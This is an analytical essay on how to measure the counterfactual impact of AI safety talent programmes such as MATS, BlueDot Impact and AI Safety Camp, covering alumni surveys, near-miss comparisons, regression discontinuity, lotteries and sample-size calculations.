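People remember a retreat or a phone call, and it makes a good turning point in the story of their career. They can't remember what would have influenced them if the retreat had not happened, such as a paper they would have read six months later. Rose mentions the view that people generally overrate particular events in their own lives, but isn't sure whether to accept it. Rose also notes that people may remember their past beliefs as closer to their present ones than they were. Someone who thinks "I always cared about this" will then give too little credit to whoever changed their mind. I don't see how to tell from the surveys which error is larger.

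The respondents also knew that they were writing to Open Philanthropy, the largest funder in their field. Six of those in the 2020 survey worked there or had close ties to it, and others had good reason to want its grants to continue. Other foundations deal with this problem by bringing in an outsider. Ford Foundation's *Closing the feedback loop* explains that the Center for Effective Philanthropy surveys Ford's grantees every two years so that they can answer anonymously.

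Respondents to the 2020 survey were willing to criticise. Rose and Zabel encouraged them to share even vague negative impressions, and only 17% of those with a non-neutral opinion of one of the 34 influences felt positively about it. But it is easier to tell a funder that you dislike some organisation than to say that the funder's own grants made no difference to you.

Open Philanthropy found that "a fair number" of the people who credited a group had started or run it. Some said that running the group drew them further in. That is plausible, but it is also plausible that a student who founds a club about a subject would have pursued the subject anyway.

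### What the rankings are good for

Many of these faults raise the scores of all the influences, so the surveys are better at comparing influences than at measuring any one of them. If gratitude and selective memory inflate the scores of student groups and conferences about equally, a funder can still learn that more people credit the groups. The comparison fails when a fault mainly affects one influence. OpenAI, for example, ranked much higher in the weighted 2020 results than in the unweighted ones, because its employees tended to have high weights and to rate their own employer as helpful.

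Rose also did not adjust the scores for the size or cost of each influence, so a large organisation could rank above a small one that achieves more per dollar. And we cannot tell from the shares of impact points whether the influences as a whole were worth funding, because the shares would add up to 100% even if all 217 respondents had been certain to enter the field without help.

The surveys may be more useful for setting an upper limit. Someone who entered the field because of a programme would probably list it among their top four influences, so the share of people who name a programme is a rough upper limit on the share who would not be in the field without it. For university groups in 2023, that limit is about 25%. The true share could be higher, since a respondent might name a friend or a book and forget that they came across both at the group. The limit also applies only to the kind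 of person in the sample. Still, these answers are hard to reconcile with a claim that university groups were decisive for half of the field at that time.

To refine this upper bound, researchers have to ask people directly what would have happened otherwise. The instructions in the 2020 questionnaire told respondents not to worry about counterfactuals at first, because a later section would ask whether another event would have had a similar impact. Rose published the results in seven posts, but none of them includes the answers to that question.

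An *EA Survey* report on the causes that people favour does include a question of this type, about the movement as a whole. The survey asked respondents how likely they would have been to get involved in effective altruism if the movement had not supported the causes that most interested them at the time. A majority (57.2%) thought it at least probable that they would have joined anyway, and 31.5% thought they probably would not have.

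## Asking participants what they would have done without the programme

Most talent programmes already survey their alumni, so the easiest way to estimate counterfactual impact is to ask alumni what they would have done otherwise. Alumni know things that outsiders can't look up, such as which job offers they had and how close they were to giving up. But they can only guess how their lives would have gone without the programme, and few programmes publish enough about their surveys for readers to judge the answers.

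For *Do AI safety talent programmes work?* (2026), Laura Thomas-Walters, an evaluation specialist with no stake in the programmes, checked what 17 of them had published. None had published a comparison with people who did not take part, and none had stated before a cohort began which outcomes it would count. Two gave the response rate of the survey behind their figures, two printed caveats beside the headline number, and one gave a full cost per outcome. Every programme that mentioned a counterfactual relied on participants' own accounts.

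The highest placement rates appeared in advertising. LASR Labs, a research programme, told potential applicants that 90% of its alumni had gone on to work in AI safety or security. Talos told potential donors that 70% of its alumni (58 of 83) had achieved similar success. Neither had published a report on its results. But Thomas-Walters could audit only what was public, and Ryan Kidd of MATS replied that Coefficient Giving had investigated MATS's impact several times without releasing the findings.

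ML4Good, an organisation outside the 17 that runs eight-day residential bootcamps, responded by publishing an impact assessment it had previously used only in a funding application. The assessment includes a response rate, an attempt to allow for people who did not reply, and a full cost per outcome. ML4Good chose its outcome measures before sending out the survey. It had no comparison group but hopes to have one for its next cohort. Its recruitment post for the spring 2026 bootcamps was much vaguer, listing places where alumni had gone but giving no total. One of those places is MATS, so MATS will probably count some of the same people among its own successes.

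### What MATS alumni said in 2024

MATS has published more than most programmes. In 2024 it surveyed alumni of its first four programmes, which ran from winter 2021–22 to summer 2023, and 72 people (46%) replied. Of these, 78% were working on alignment (research on making AI systems do what people intend), 49% in a job or internship and 29% independently. The true share among all alumni surveyed was between about 36%, if none of the roughly 85 who did not reply was working on alignment, and about 90%, if all of them were.

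Even a complete count would only show where alumni had ended up. The main counterfactual question concerned publications, and 78% of respondents said that theirs "possibly" or "probably" would not have happened without MATS. If "possibly" means a 20% chance and "probably" a 75% chance, MATS would have been responsible for between about 16% of the publications, if everyone in the 78% had answered "possibly", and nearly 60%, if everyone had answered "probably". MATS must have had the separate counts, but it published only the total.

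A fellow who would not have produced a publication without MATS might still have become a safety researcher. The most common kind of publication was a LessWrong post, and a fellow who would otherwise have spent the summer on a doctorate in the same subject would not have written that post either. Kidd says that MATS's main goal is to get talented people into safety careers as fast as possible, so the most useful thing to ask its alumni is how much later they would have started without it. In the published results, 10% of alumni thought MATS had brought their publication forward by more than six months and 14% by one to six months, but there are no such figures for careers.

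Some individual answers are hard to interpret. One respondent had organised two conferences on singular learning theory, a mathematical approach to how neural networks learn. When asked about MATS's role, the respondent ticked three boxes that could not all be true of a single conference: probably no version of it would have happened otherwise, MATS sped it up by less than six months, and MATS sped it up by more than six months.

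Other alumni were not sure that MATS had influenced them for the better. One would probably not have gone into technical research without MATS, but put the chance that this was an improvement at less than 70%. Another found the experience slightly negative overall and said it had slowed their involvement in the field. A count of everyone whose career MATS had changed would include both.

### The fellows who would have come unpaid

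In the same survey, 30% of alumni said they would have taken part without a stipend, which was $4,800 a month in summer 2023. Thomas-Walters thinks the 30% figure may be the most significant number in MATS's report, because people keen enough to do a research fellowship unpaid are the most likely to have found their way into alignment anyway. On that view, MATS may be measuring how well it selects people and presenting the result as the effect of the programme.

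This suspicion is reasonable, but the 30% figure isn't enough to settle it. The survey question was about MATS without the money but with the mentor, the office and the other fellows, whereas without the programme participants would have had none of these. Someone might agree to come unpaid because they had no other way to get a mentor, in which case their willingness would suggest that MATS mattered a lot.

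Alumni valued the things that the question left in place. 72% said mentorship was the most valuable part of MATS or a significant part of its value, and 82% said the same of their peers. These ratings don't settle what alumni would have done without the programme either, since someone who valued a good mentor could still have found another one elsewhere.

The remaining 70% are no easier to classify, because a graduate with rent to pay could turn down an unpaid fellowship and take a paid safety job instead. The question is a good guide to how much MATS needs to pay, and MATS used alumni feedback this way when it cut the stipend from $40 an hour to $30 for its winter 2023–24 programme.

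MATS came closer to the counterfactual when it asked the 63 scholars on that winter programme how they might otherwise have spent the winter. Scholars could give several answers, so the results show which alternatives they had in mind but not which was most likely. The question also covered only that winter, and a scholar who would have spent it finishing a master's degree might have joined a safety team the following autumn.

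### A second survey with a faulty summary

MATS surveyed its alumni again in the third quarter of 2025 and received 123 replies. The results appear in *MATS fellow selection* (2026), an analysis with no named author or publisher. It uses MATS's internal application records and makes recommendations for the autumn 2026 intake, so it almost certainly comes from MATS staff or someone working for them.

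One table in the MATS survey results covers 106 alumni, grouped by the latest programme they attended. Between 83% and 100% of each group reported working at an AI safety organisation, or about 95% overall, but the written summary below the table gives the figure as "50–80%+". The table also lists about 80% of the alumni as working at frontier AI companies. This includes all 18 people in the most recent group, 94% of whom are also listed at AI safety organisations. That much overlap is hard to believe, even though the companies have safety teams. The analyst may have sorted the employers wrongly, so it would be unwise to quote either column as a placement rate.

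The sample is also small for some programmes. The table includes only ten people whose latest programme was the fifth, which had 63 scholars. All ten had published something since, compared with a third of the most recent group. Older alumni have had more time to publish, but those who had published may also have been more willing to fill in the form.

Alumni also said how MATS had helped them. They most often mentioned better research or technical skills (32 mentions), followed by a stronger CV (30), professional connections (24), a reference from a mentor (21) and one-to-one support from staff (13). The written summary ranks connections and CVs well above skills, which is true only if CVs, connections and references count as one category. The difference matters to a funder because better skills improve the work alumni do, while a stronger CV may only put one candidate ahead of another for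 the same job.

When Kidd answered Thomas-Walters's audit in 2026, he quoted the 2024 survey and said that MATS was working on an updated impact analysis.

### BlueDot's 25%

In November 2026, BlueDot Impact stated on its home page that "25% of our graduates land impactful roles within six months of completing a course." It did not define an impactful role there, explain how it found out who had one, or give the number of graduates behind the percentage.

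The choice of denominator could make a large difference. Suppose 1,000 people start a BlueDot course, 600 finish it and 150 of those graduates later hold a suitable role. That is 25% of graduates but 15% of those who started. If 50 of the 150 were already in such a role when they applied, only 10% of starters moved into one. If half of the remaining 100 would have moved within six months without the course, it changed the short-term outcome for 5% of starters.

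BlueDot did better with its study of the 2022 course, which had a clear denominator and took account of people's earlier plans. But *2022 AI Alignment Course* (2024), BlueDot's LessWrong post of the study, still used the flattering comparison in its subtitle, "5→37% working on AI safety". That share rose by 32 percentage points over two years in which the whole field was growing, whereas the 20 likely extra entrants are only 6% of the 342 people with offers.

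### How 80,000 Hours looked for changed careers

80,000 Hours has more trouble following up its users than a fellowship does, because many of them only read its articles or listen to its podcast, and it has no full list of them. It relied on users to report their "significant plan changes", but a plain count of these gives a student who switches between two useful master's degrees the same weight as someone who leaves banking to start a safety organisation.

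By 2022, staff were scoring individual plan changes, with values that included 0, 0.1 and 10. If the scores are simply added, one change rated 10 counts as much as a hundred rated 0.1. Scoring makes the total much more informative about the size of the changes, but also makes it depend on a few high scores that staff give to their own organisation's work. It does not improve the evidence about who caused the change, which still begins with the user's own account.

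Staff at 80,000 Hours had to look hard for people whose careers had changed when they ran their 2022 user survey. They promoted it in the newsletter and on the podcast, and bought advertisements on Facebook and Instagram. They also emailed users whose plan changes they had already rated from 1 to 10, and others who had said that 80,000 Hours helped them get a particular job. Team leaders wrote personally to people their programmes had influenced. This approach is good for finding career changes but poor for estimating how common they are. Staff also emailed some of the people they had turned down for career advice, which would have made the sample a little less one-sided.

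In the survey, 61% of respondents named 80,000 Hours as the effective altruism resource with the most influence on their careers, but this figure partly reflects whom 80,000 Hours invited to take the survey. A more useful result is that 61% had already heard of effective altruism when they first came across 80,000 Hours. The survey also asked respondents which of several descriptions applied to them when 80,000 Hours helped get them involved. People can answer this from memory, without imagining what they would otherwise have done, and the evaluator can then estimate how likely someone in that position was to get involved anyway.

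### An outside assessment of AI Safety Camp

AI Safety Camp puts people into small teams that work on a research project for a few weeks, mostly online. It has run on far less money than MATS or BlueDot, but it is the only one of Thomas-Walters's 17 programmes that commissioned an outside assessment and published it in full. Kidd thinks that the camp did so because it was struggling to raise funds, and that richer programmes had less reason to.

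The camp's organisers paid Arb Research, a consultancy, $10,000 for the investigation. Arb had ties to the camp, since its directors, Yagudin and Gavin Leech, had both attended it. Sam Holton carried out the investigation independently, but Yagudin, Leech and the organisers could all comment before Holton and Yagudin published the results in January 2024.

Only 24 people answered Holton's questionnaire, about a tenth of everyone who had ever taken part. Arb therefore also looked up 101 participants from three online camps and checked whether they had published research before and after the camp. Arb ignored papers that came directly out of their camp projects. The two methods produced four estimates of the share of participants whom the camp had brought into the field.

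| How Arb counted | People | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Published on AI or AI safety after the camp but not before | 21 of 101 | 20.8% |
| The same, leaving out people with earlier research experience in AI or a related field | 8 of 101 | 7.9% |
| Told the survey that the camp was pivotal in starting alignment work | 4 of 24 | 16.7% |
| The same four people, assuming that the camp was pivotal for nobody else | 4 of 249 | 1.6% |

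The highest estimate is 13 times the lowest. Holton thought 7.9% was the most reasonable, and concluded with 70% confidence that future camps would turn 5 to 10% of participants into researchers who would not otherwise have joined the field. That range is narrow for an estimate based on eight people, since sampling error alone would allow anything from about 4% to 15%.

Arb's filter is also a rough substitute for the counterfactual. It removes people who already had research experience, on the assumption that they needed the camp less. But it would exclude a machine learning researcher with no interest in safety, whom the camp could plausibly convert, and keep a student who had never published but had been planning a career in AI safety for years. Holton and Yagudin acknowledge that the camp attracts people who are already interested, so those who seem to have made a big move into the field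 may not have needed the camp.

The survey answers have a similar problem on a smaller scale. One of the respondents who called the camp pivotal was Leech, the co-founder of the firm doing the assessment, and in a sample of 24 each person accounts for about four percentage points. Another eight respondents said that the camp had nudged them towards alignment but that they were already heading there, which is a useful distinction for a questionnaire to draw.

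Even so, the results gave Holton a more favourable view of the camp. Holton had expected virtually all participants to be heading into AI safety already, but found several clear cases of people who had changed direction after the camp. One was Fabien Roger, who went on to Redwood Research.

To estimate the cost of each new researcher, Arb assumed about 100 participants a year and a budget of between $60,000 and $300,000. Its published estimate of $12,000 to $30,000 combines the small budget with the 5% rate and the large budget with the 10% rate. The other two combinations give $6,000 and $60,000, so the real uncertainty is tenfold. For comparison, Holton and Yagudin calculated that the Long-Term Future Fund, which makes grants to individuals, was paying people at a rate of about $53,000 a year while they learned the necessary skills.

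These figures cover only what the camp spends. One former participant said in the comments that the camp led to BlueDot's course, then two rounds of MATS, then a grant for independent research. If that career depended on the camp, the camp deserves credit, but $30,000 would not have paid for all of those steps. Kidd objects on similar grounds to comparing the cost of a new recruit with the cost of funding an existing researcher, because most recruits need training and a mentor before they can contribute much, and mentors are scarcer than money.

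Commenters also converted the result into researcher-years. If each recruit costs $30,000 and works for ten years, $1 million buys 333 researcher-years. The total falls to about 75 if future work is discounted by 20% a year, as in the Center for AI Safety's model, and only half of the recruits become research scientists, with the rest counting for nothing. A three-year delay before recruits start work would halve that total. These assumptions affect the estimate as much as the disagreement over how many people the camp brought in.

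Arb's preferred figure of 8% is close to the 6% from BlueDot's 2022 course, which is mildly encouraging. Both figures come from cheap programmes for people near the start of their careers, and different evaluators used different records. But both sets of evaluators looked at successful alumni and judged which of them had seemed unlikely to succeed beforehand, so both figures could be wrong in the same way.

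### How to ask better

A programme could improve most of these estimates at very little cost. Cheap surveys are also common outside AI safety, and *The Impact Sector is Confusing Satisfaction with Impact* (Taborda Burgos, Bouchot and Hansen, 2026) attributes their spread among social investors to the expense of more rigorous methods. But asking participants about their alternatives costs no more than asking how much they enjoyed the programme.

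The best time to ask is before the programme starts, when participants can describe their plans and other offers without having to reconstruct them two years later. BlueDot used application forms, which is much better than relying on memory, but applicants to an AI safety course have a reason to sound committed to the field. Some of the 85 alumni who had tentative plans to enter it may have been less serious than they seemed. A short questionnaire after admission, which staff promise not to use for selection or job references, should get more candid answers.

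Programmes should also record the earlier plans of participants who never enter the field. BlueDot Impact reported the earlier plans of the 105 people who had moved into AI safety, but not those of the 219 who were still doing something else. If 100 of the 342 participants had planned to enter and 85 of them did, such plans are a strong predictor of entry. If 250 had planned to and 85 did, most people with such plans don't follow through, and it is more plausible that the course made a difference to some of the 85.

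The question should specify what participants are meant to imagine. "Without this programme" could mean that the participant was rejected, that the programme never existed, or that no such programmes existed. A funder deciding on one grant could ask: "Suppose this fellowship had been cancelled this year and everything else had gone ahead. What is the chance that you would be working full time on AI safety one year from now? Two years? Three?"

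An evaluator can calculate researcher-years directly from probabilities with dates. Suppose a new fellow puts her chance of working in the field without the fellowship at 20% in the first year, 40% in the second and 50% in the third. Her expected work over the three years is then 0.2 + 0.4 + 0.5 = 1.1 researcher-years. If she does the fellowship and then works in the field for all three years, the estimated gain is 1.9 researcher-years. Asking only whether she would "probably" have entered anyway would miss most of this gain, because much of it comes from starting sooner. One person's result depends a lot on luck, but the average over a cohort is informative.

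If a questionnaire offers answers in words, each person should be able to choose only one, and the programme should publish the number who chose each, counting "possibly" and "probably" separately. Likelihood and delay should be separate questions, so that nobody can report both that something would never have happened and that it happened three months early. Jesse Hoogland, who runs the research organisation Timaeus, addressed both likelihood and delay when telling MATS that something like Timaeus's research agenda would probably have come into existence anyway, but that MATS had probably accelerated it by more than a year. Blank answers should stay blank. The form for the 2022 80,000 Hours survey entered 2011 for anyone who skipped the question about when they had first used the service, and staff had to discard every answer of 2011.

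Programmes can find out what happened to many of the people who don't reply. Providence College's *Graduate First Destination Outcomes* reports a "knowledge rate", the share of graduates whose destination the college knows. Of 294 people who had recently finished graduate programmes there, 66 replied to the survey and staff found another 126 through LinkedIn and other sources, which raised the rate from 22% to 65%. AI safety programmes are much smaller, so one staff member could look up a whole cohort in a day or two. A LinkedIn page shows where someone works but not where they would otherwise have worked, which is another reason to collect forecasts on the first day, when everyone is present.

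Forecasts made beforehand can still be wrong. People tend to be optimistic about their own plans. If a fellow says she has a 70% chance of entering the field without help, the true figure may be 40%, and the programme will get too little credit. An applicant who had never thought about how many safety jobs there are might underestimate her chances by just as much. Researchers could measure how far off such forecasts are by asking the same questions of applicants who narrowly missed a place and then following them up.

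## Comparing participants with applicants who narrowly missed out

In a near-miss comparison, an evaluator follows the careers of the last people a programme admitted and the first people it turned away. The second group shows what happened to similar people who did not take part. Suppose a fellowship scores its applicants and takes the top 60. Eighteen months later, 70% of those who came 41st to 60th are working in AI safety, and so are 55% of those who came 61st to 80th. The estimated effect of the fellowship is the difference, 15 percentage points.

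The estimate is right only if the two groups would have done equally well without the fellowship. Applicants 60 and 61 are probably much alike, but applicant 41 may well be stronger than applicant 80, so part of the 15 points could be a selection effect. Even a rough comparison like this would be better evidence than self-reports. All 17 programmes in Thomas-Walters's audit could make one, since they score their applicants and turn most of them away.

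### Looking for a jump at the line

A regression discontinuity design allows for the fact that better applicants tend to have better careers. The evaluator plots each applicant's outcome against their score, fits one line to the people below the cutoff and another to the people above it, and measures the gap between the two lines at the cutoff. As an equation:

outcome = *a* + *τ* × admitted + *f*(score − cutoff) + chance

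Here *a* is a constant, "admitted" is 1 for people who got in and 0 for everyone else, and *f* is a smooth curve showing how outcomes rise with score. The jump at the cutoff, *τ*, is the effect of the programme. The design assumes that nothing else changes suddenly at the cutoff, which would be false if selectors had raised their friends' scores to get them in. Evaluators therefore check whether applicants bunch just above the cutoff, and whether people on either side of it had similar records before they applied.

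*The Matthew effect in science funding* (Bol, de Vaan and van de Rijt, 2018) used this design to study €250,000 Dutch grants for recent PhD graduates. The funder awarded grants to every applicant who scored above a cutoff and to nobody below it, so the researchers could compare applicants one or two ranks above the cutoff with those one or two ranks below. Of the narrow losers, 10% later won a mid-career grant, compared with 26% of the narrow winners, and 19% became full professors, compared with 28%. Over eight years, the winners received about €180,000 more in later funding, not counting the original grant. Ranking one or two places higher made no such difference elsewhere in the list, which is good evidence that the award itself caused the gap.

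However, the winners did not publish more or get more citations. Bol and colleagues traced part of the funding gap to losers applying less often, since only 40% of them applied for a mid-career grant, compared with 59% of winners. *Impact of early career medical research funding on subsequent publication outcomes* found a similar pattern in Britain. Winners there brought in more research income later but showed no other overall difference in academic output, although women who won did gain citations. A fellowship could likewise give its alumni confidence and a name that employers recognise without making them better researchers, and an evaluator who counted only jobs would miss this.

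Researchers have since repeated the Dutch comparison with 14 funding programmes in Europe and North America. Among all applicants, 26% of those who won early funding also won later funding, compared with 15% of those who did not, a gap of 11 points. Among applicants close to the line, the figures were 20% and 18%, a gap of 2 points. So most of the 11-point gap was a selection effect, and simply comparing winners with losers would have exaggerated the value of winning several times over.

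### When admission does not strictly follow the score

Many programmes make exceptions to their own ranking, and some applicants turn down their offers. *The Effects of Business Accelerators on Venture Performance* (Gonzalez-Uribe and Leatherbee, 2017) studies a programme where both happened. Start-Up Chile, a government programme, gave young companies about $40,000 and a shared office for six months. Outside judges ranked the applicants, and each round normally had room for 100 companies. But officials favoured some early-stage companies, and places that companies declined usually went to others further down the list. As a result, ranking above the cutoff raised a company's chance of taking part by only about 16 percentage points.

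A "fuzzy" regression discontinuity corrects for this by dividing the jump in outcomes by the jump in participation. If crossing the line raises participation by 50 percentage points and success by 10, the estimated effect is 10 ÷ 0.5 = 20 percentage points for companies whose participation depended on which side of the line they fell. The method also assumes that crossing the line affects success only by getting companies into the programme.

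Start-Up Chile had a second cutoff. Two months in, participants could pitch for a place in a school that offered monthly guidance meetings and introductions. Scoring at least 3.6 raised their chance of a place by about 52 percentage points. Gonzalez-Uribe and Leatherbee estimated that the school, on top of the money and office, roughly tripled the capital a company raised and doubled its staff from 0.9 to 1.8. They found no evidence that the money and office helped on their own. This finding deserves less weight than the school result, because the first cutoff raised participation by 16 percentage points, which leaves a lot of room for error. Leatherbee also sat on the programme's advisory board. A similar study of a research fellowship could help show whether mentoring matters more than the stipend.

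The study also suggests a promising way to collect the data. Only 9% of the applicants surveyed responded, but the researchers had also looked up all 3,258 applicants on sites such as LinkedIn and Facebook. Thomas-Walters suggests looking up AI safety applicants in the same way, with full-time work in the field 18 months after the admission decision as the main outcome and publications as the second.

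### Lotteries, and comparing changes

A lottery is the best way to make the two groups alike. If 200 applicants are good enough for 100 places, the programme can draw names, and the two groups will differ only by chance. The evaluator still has to assume that nobody tampered with the draw and trace the losers as thoroughly as the winners. A lottery gives the average effect on everyone who entered the draw, not just on applicants near the admissions cutoff.

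Selective programmes have done this. *STEM Summer Programs for Underrepresented Youth Increase STEM Degrees* (Cohodes, Ho and Robles, 2022) reports a randomised trial of summer programmes for high-school students at an elite technical institution. Students offered places were more likely to graduate from elite colleges and to take degrees in science and engineering. One important reason seems to be that they learned how college applications work and applied more ambitiously. These were able students who had already chosen to apply, so the trial is a counterexample to the idea that selective programmes only pick people who would have succeeded anyway.

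When the groups differ from the start, an evaluator can compare how much each one changes, a method called difference-in-differences. If conference attendees increase their reading about AI safety from 10 to 14 hours a month, and other people increase theirs from 4 to 6, the estimated effect is 4 − 2 = 2 hours a month. This assumes that both groups would have changed by the same amount without the conference. The method adds little when the outcome is entry into the field, because nobody in either group works in the field beforehand, so there is no initial difference to subtract.

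James Fodor and Miles Tidmarsh, who helped organise the effective altruism conference EAGxAustralia 2023, used this method to study its effects. They surveyed attendees and non-attendees, the latter mostly from the mailing list, before the conference and again six months later. In 2024 they reported on 38 attendees and 40 non-attendees who had answered both surveys. Across 20 measures, such as events attended and the priority people gave to AI risk, they found only one significant difference. Donations fell by about A$1,260 among non-attendees and hardly changed among attendees. Fodor and Tidmarsh attributed this mainly to a few large donors who made their yearly donation during the six months covered by the first survey.

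This is a useful warning against relying on enthusiastic feedback forms, but it is weak evidence that the conference did nothing. A commenter calculated that a study of this size would detect a difference of 0.2 points on the questionnaire's scales (one person in five moving up a level) only 23% of the time. Raising that to 80% would take about 200 people per group. The groups were also very different at the start. Attendees could ask a favour of 13 people in the movement, on average, and non-attendees of five, so it is hard to be confident that the two groups would otherwise have changed by the same amount. Thomas-Walters points out that the conference had an admissions process, which the organisers could have used to find a closer comparison group.

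### Which line to use at MATS

MATS's data on its summer 2026 selection show how a near-miss comparison might work. According to MATS's *How many applicants made it to each stage?*, 2,203 people applied and 804 reached the last stage, where they applied to particular mentors. The mentors ranked 189 of them, of whom 126 received offers and 63 went on a waiting list.

The obvious cutoff to use is the one for entry to the last stage, since it depends largely on a numerical score that a language model produces from a rubric. But narrowly clearing it rarely led to a place. MATS's *How does composite percentile predict outcomes in detail?* reports that, among last-stage applicants for empirical research, mentors ranked 19% of the lowest tenth and 7%, 30% and 2% of the next three tenths. Its conclusion that people near the bottom of this stage "essentially never get ranked" is therefore an overstatement.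 About two-thirds of ranked applicants got offers, so reaching the last stage gave an applicant in the lowest tenth roughly a 13% chance of one.

That jump is too small to be of much use. If MATS raised a fellow's chance of entering the field by 20 points, people just above this cutoff would be only 0.13 × 20 = 2.6 points more likely to enter than people just below it. An evaluator would need more than 5,000 people on each side to detect that difference reliably, but MATS had only 2,203 applicants in total.

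The waiting list is a much better comparison group. Everyone on it impressed at least one mentor enough to be ranked, and their admission rate initially differs from that of people with offers by close to 100 percentage points. MATS has no single ranking at this stage, because each research stream makes its own list. But Bol and colleagues ordered applicants by how many ranks they were from the funding cutoff, and an evaluator could do the same with MATS's lists, comparing the last person each stream accepted with the first it put on the waiting list. Anyone who gets a place because another applicant drops out should stay in the waiting-list group for the analysis. Moving them would undermine the comparison, because people who are still free to accept a late offer may differ from the rest.

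### How much the ranking tells us

All this assumes that applicants just above and just below the line are about equally promising. MATS's records suggest that they are, because its selectors cannot predict very well who will do good work. MATS's *What application features predict mentor-eval scores?* compares fellows' applications with their mentors' later ratings. The applications explained 8% of the variance in ratings in one cohort, 34% in the next and 26% in the one after. MATS concludes that fine-grained ranking among the top fifth of applicants is "largely guesswork".

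The timed coding test is an example. In three cohorts, a randomly chosen applicant whom MATS admitted had a 70 to 78% chance of having outscored a randomly chosen applicant it rejected, yet MATS found almost no correlation between fellows' test scores and their mentors' ratings. If this holds for rejected applicants too, the test was separating people who would have done about equally well, which makes it easier for an evaluator to compare them.

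These figures probably make selection look worse than it is. Only fellows have mentor ratings, so the analysis leaves out the weak applicants whom selectors correctly rejected. The ratings are also imperfect, and each cohort's analysis covers only 55 to 67 people. These limitations matter little when comparing applicants just above and below the cutoff, because that comparison depends only on whether selectors can tell similar candidates apart. A more important limitation is that the ratings measure performance during the fellowship. Two applicants could be equally good researchers, but one might be much more determined to work on safety, so an evaluator should also check that the two groups had similar plans and experience when they applied.

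*Evaluations (of new AI Safety researchers) can be noisy*, a LessWrong post by LawrenceC, who has worked at Redwood Research and the Alignment Research Center, gives some evidence about longer-term promise. An anonymous senior researcher gave LawrenceC ratings of 60 junior people who already cared about AI safety when the researcher met them. The ratings covered how promising each person had seemed at the time and how promising they seemed now, on a ten-point scale. The average change was only 0.05 points, but the standard deviation was 1.37, which is large when most ratings fell between 5 and 8. The two people who now seemed best had at first seemed "somewhat above average" and "below average". The researcher was guessing the earlier ratings from memory, and hindsight usually makes first impressions seem more accurate than they were, so the true noise may be greater.

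### What rejected applicants do next

People who narrowly miss a place often pursue other opportunities, which makes them harder to use as a comparison group. *Advancing biomedical science through investments in elite training* describes how scientists who fail to win elite fellowships look for a post on a mentor's grant, try other funders or apply again. Future Academy, a general career fellowship in the effective altruism movement, surveyed the 30 best applicants it had turned away. Only 14 replied, and four of those had done something similar elsewhere.

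Many also reapply to the same programme. MATS's *Do returning applicants do better than first-timers?* reports that 26% of summer 2026 applicants had applied before. Mentors ranked 15.2% of them, compared with 6.2% of first-timers, so returning applicants made up nearly half of those ranked. Some people on one round's waiting list will therefore become fellows in a later round, and the comparison group will include people who took part in the programme.

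The evaluator can correct for this in the same way as at Start-Up Chile. Suppose 95% of those with offers take part, 20% of the waiting list gets in later, and those with offers are 12 percentage points more likely to enter the field. The estimated effect of taking part is 12 ÷ (0.95 − 0.20) = 16 percentage points. This estimate leaves out some of the benefit, because a fellow may start a year earlier than a near-miss applicant even if both end up in the field.

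Whether to correct for rejected applicants joining other programmes depends on the question. A funder deciding whether to renew MATS's grant should not make this correction, because a near-miss applicant who joins LASR Labs instead is part of the baseline. A funder asking whether fellowships work at all needs a comparison group that did no fellowship, so rejected MATS applicants are the wrong group to use.

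Rejection can also do harm. LawrenceC has met people who gave up on AI safety after MATS turned them down. If rejection discourages near-miss applicants, the gap between them and the fellows will grow, and the programme will seem to have a larger effect. But these applicants would not have been discouraged if the programme had never existed, so a simple near-miss comparison counts harm done by the programme as a benefit.

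Competition for jobs creates a similar error. Suppose 100 alumni and 100 near-miss applicants compete for 100 jobs, and the fellowship adds nothing except a line on a CV. Employers would hire 50 people from each group without the fellowship, but with it they hire 60 alumni and 40 near-miss applicants. Comparing the two groups gives an effect of 20 percentage points, but the fellowship has raised each alumnus's chance of being hired by only 10 points and added nobody to the field. All the designs in this section, including lotteries, assume that admitting one applicant does not affect the others' outcomes.

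Evaluators can also go wrong by following only the near-miss applicants who stay visible. *Early-career setback and future career impact* reports that scientists who narrowly missed early grants from America's National Institutes of Health later did better work than narrow winners, and that the gap in funding from the institutes disappeared after five years. The researchers who studied the 14 funding programmes found a similar pattern, but suspect it arose because rejected scientists tended to reapply only if they were doing especially well. In AI safety, an evaluator who looked up only the near-miss applicants still applying for fellowships would be comparing the most determined of them with all the fellows.

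### How many people it takes

The number of people needed in each group depends on the share who would enter the field without the programme (*p*₀) and the share who enter with it (*p*₁):

*n* = 7.84 × [*p*₀(1 − *p*₀) + *p*₁(1 − *p*₁)] ÷ (*p*₁ − *p*₀)²

The 7.84 comes from the usual standards, which are a 5% risk of seeing an effect that isn't there and an 80% chance of detecting one that is. If 40% of near-miss applicants enter the field, the formula gives these numbers:

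| Rise in entry to detect | People needed in each group | Waiting lists of 63 needed |
|---|---|---|
| 25 points (40% to 65%) | 59 | 1 |
| 20 points | 95 | 2 |
| 15 points | 170 | 3 |
| 10 points | 385 | 6 or 7 |
| 5 points | 1,529 | 25 |

With about 60 people in each group, a study of one MATS round could reliably detect only a rise of about 25 percentage points or more. If the true effect were 10 points, the study would miss it about four times in five, and a careless reader might conclude that MATS does not work. Partial treatment increases the sample needed. If participation differs between the groups by 75 points instead of 100, detecting a 10-point effect takes about 680 people per group. A full regression discontinuity needs even more people, often several times as many, because the evaluator has to estimate how outcomes rise with score on each side of the cutoff as well as the jump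 at the cutoff.

Most programmes are smaller than MATS, so Thomas-Walters recommends pooling their data. A pooled study gives one average for programmes that may differ greatly, but it would show where rejected applicants went, since the same names would appear in several programmes' records. Data from past rounds can be included too. Comparing the dates on which people started their first safety jobs, instead of only whether they had one by a deadline, would also get more information from each person and detect whether participants entered the field sooner.

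The programmes could do most of this with records they already have. But they collected application scores to choose participants, so Thomas-Walters advises them to ask past applicants for consent or document a legal basis for using the data, and to add a consent box to future forms. A commenter on the audit worried that a programme could run the analysis privately and publish only a flattering result. Announcing the outcome measures and method in advance would make that harder, as would having careers classified by someone who does not know which applicants got in.

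### Should MATS hold a lottery?

Another commenter on the audit, who works in global health, suggested that MATS fill one round by lottery from among its best applicants. Ryan Kidd of MATS objected that mentors choose the fellows, and that MATS can't force these volunteers to take people they don't want. He said strong mentors are also scarcer than strong fellows, so a slightly worse choice of fellow could waste mentors' time, which is hard to replace. He thinks the world may have only a few years before AI matches human abilities, and that every cohort matters. Finally, he said the most important results, such as new organisations, usually take 6 to 18 months to appear, so a lottery would take a long time to give an answer.

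Thomas-Walters replied that these are reasons to do a retrospective study, which would not require MATS to randomise anything or ask mentors to accept fellows they did not choose. It would also involve little waiting, since fellows from 2024 have already had more than 18 months to find work. Kidd's objections don't apply to a retrospective study, and MATS has little reason not to do one.

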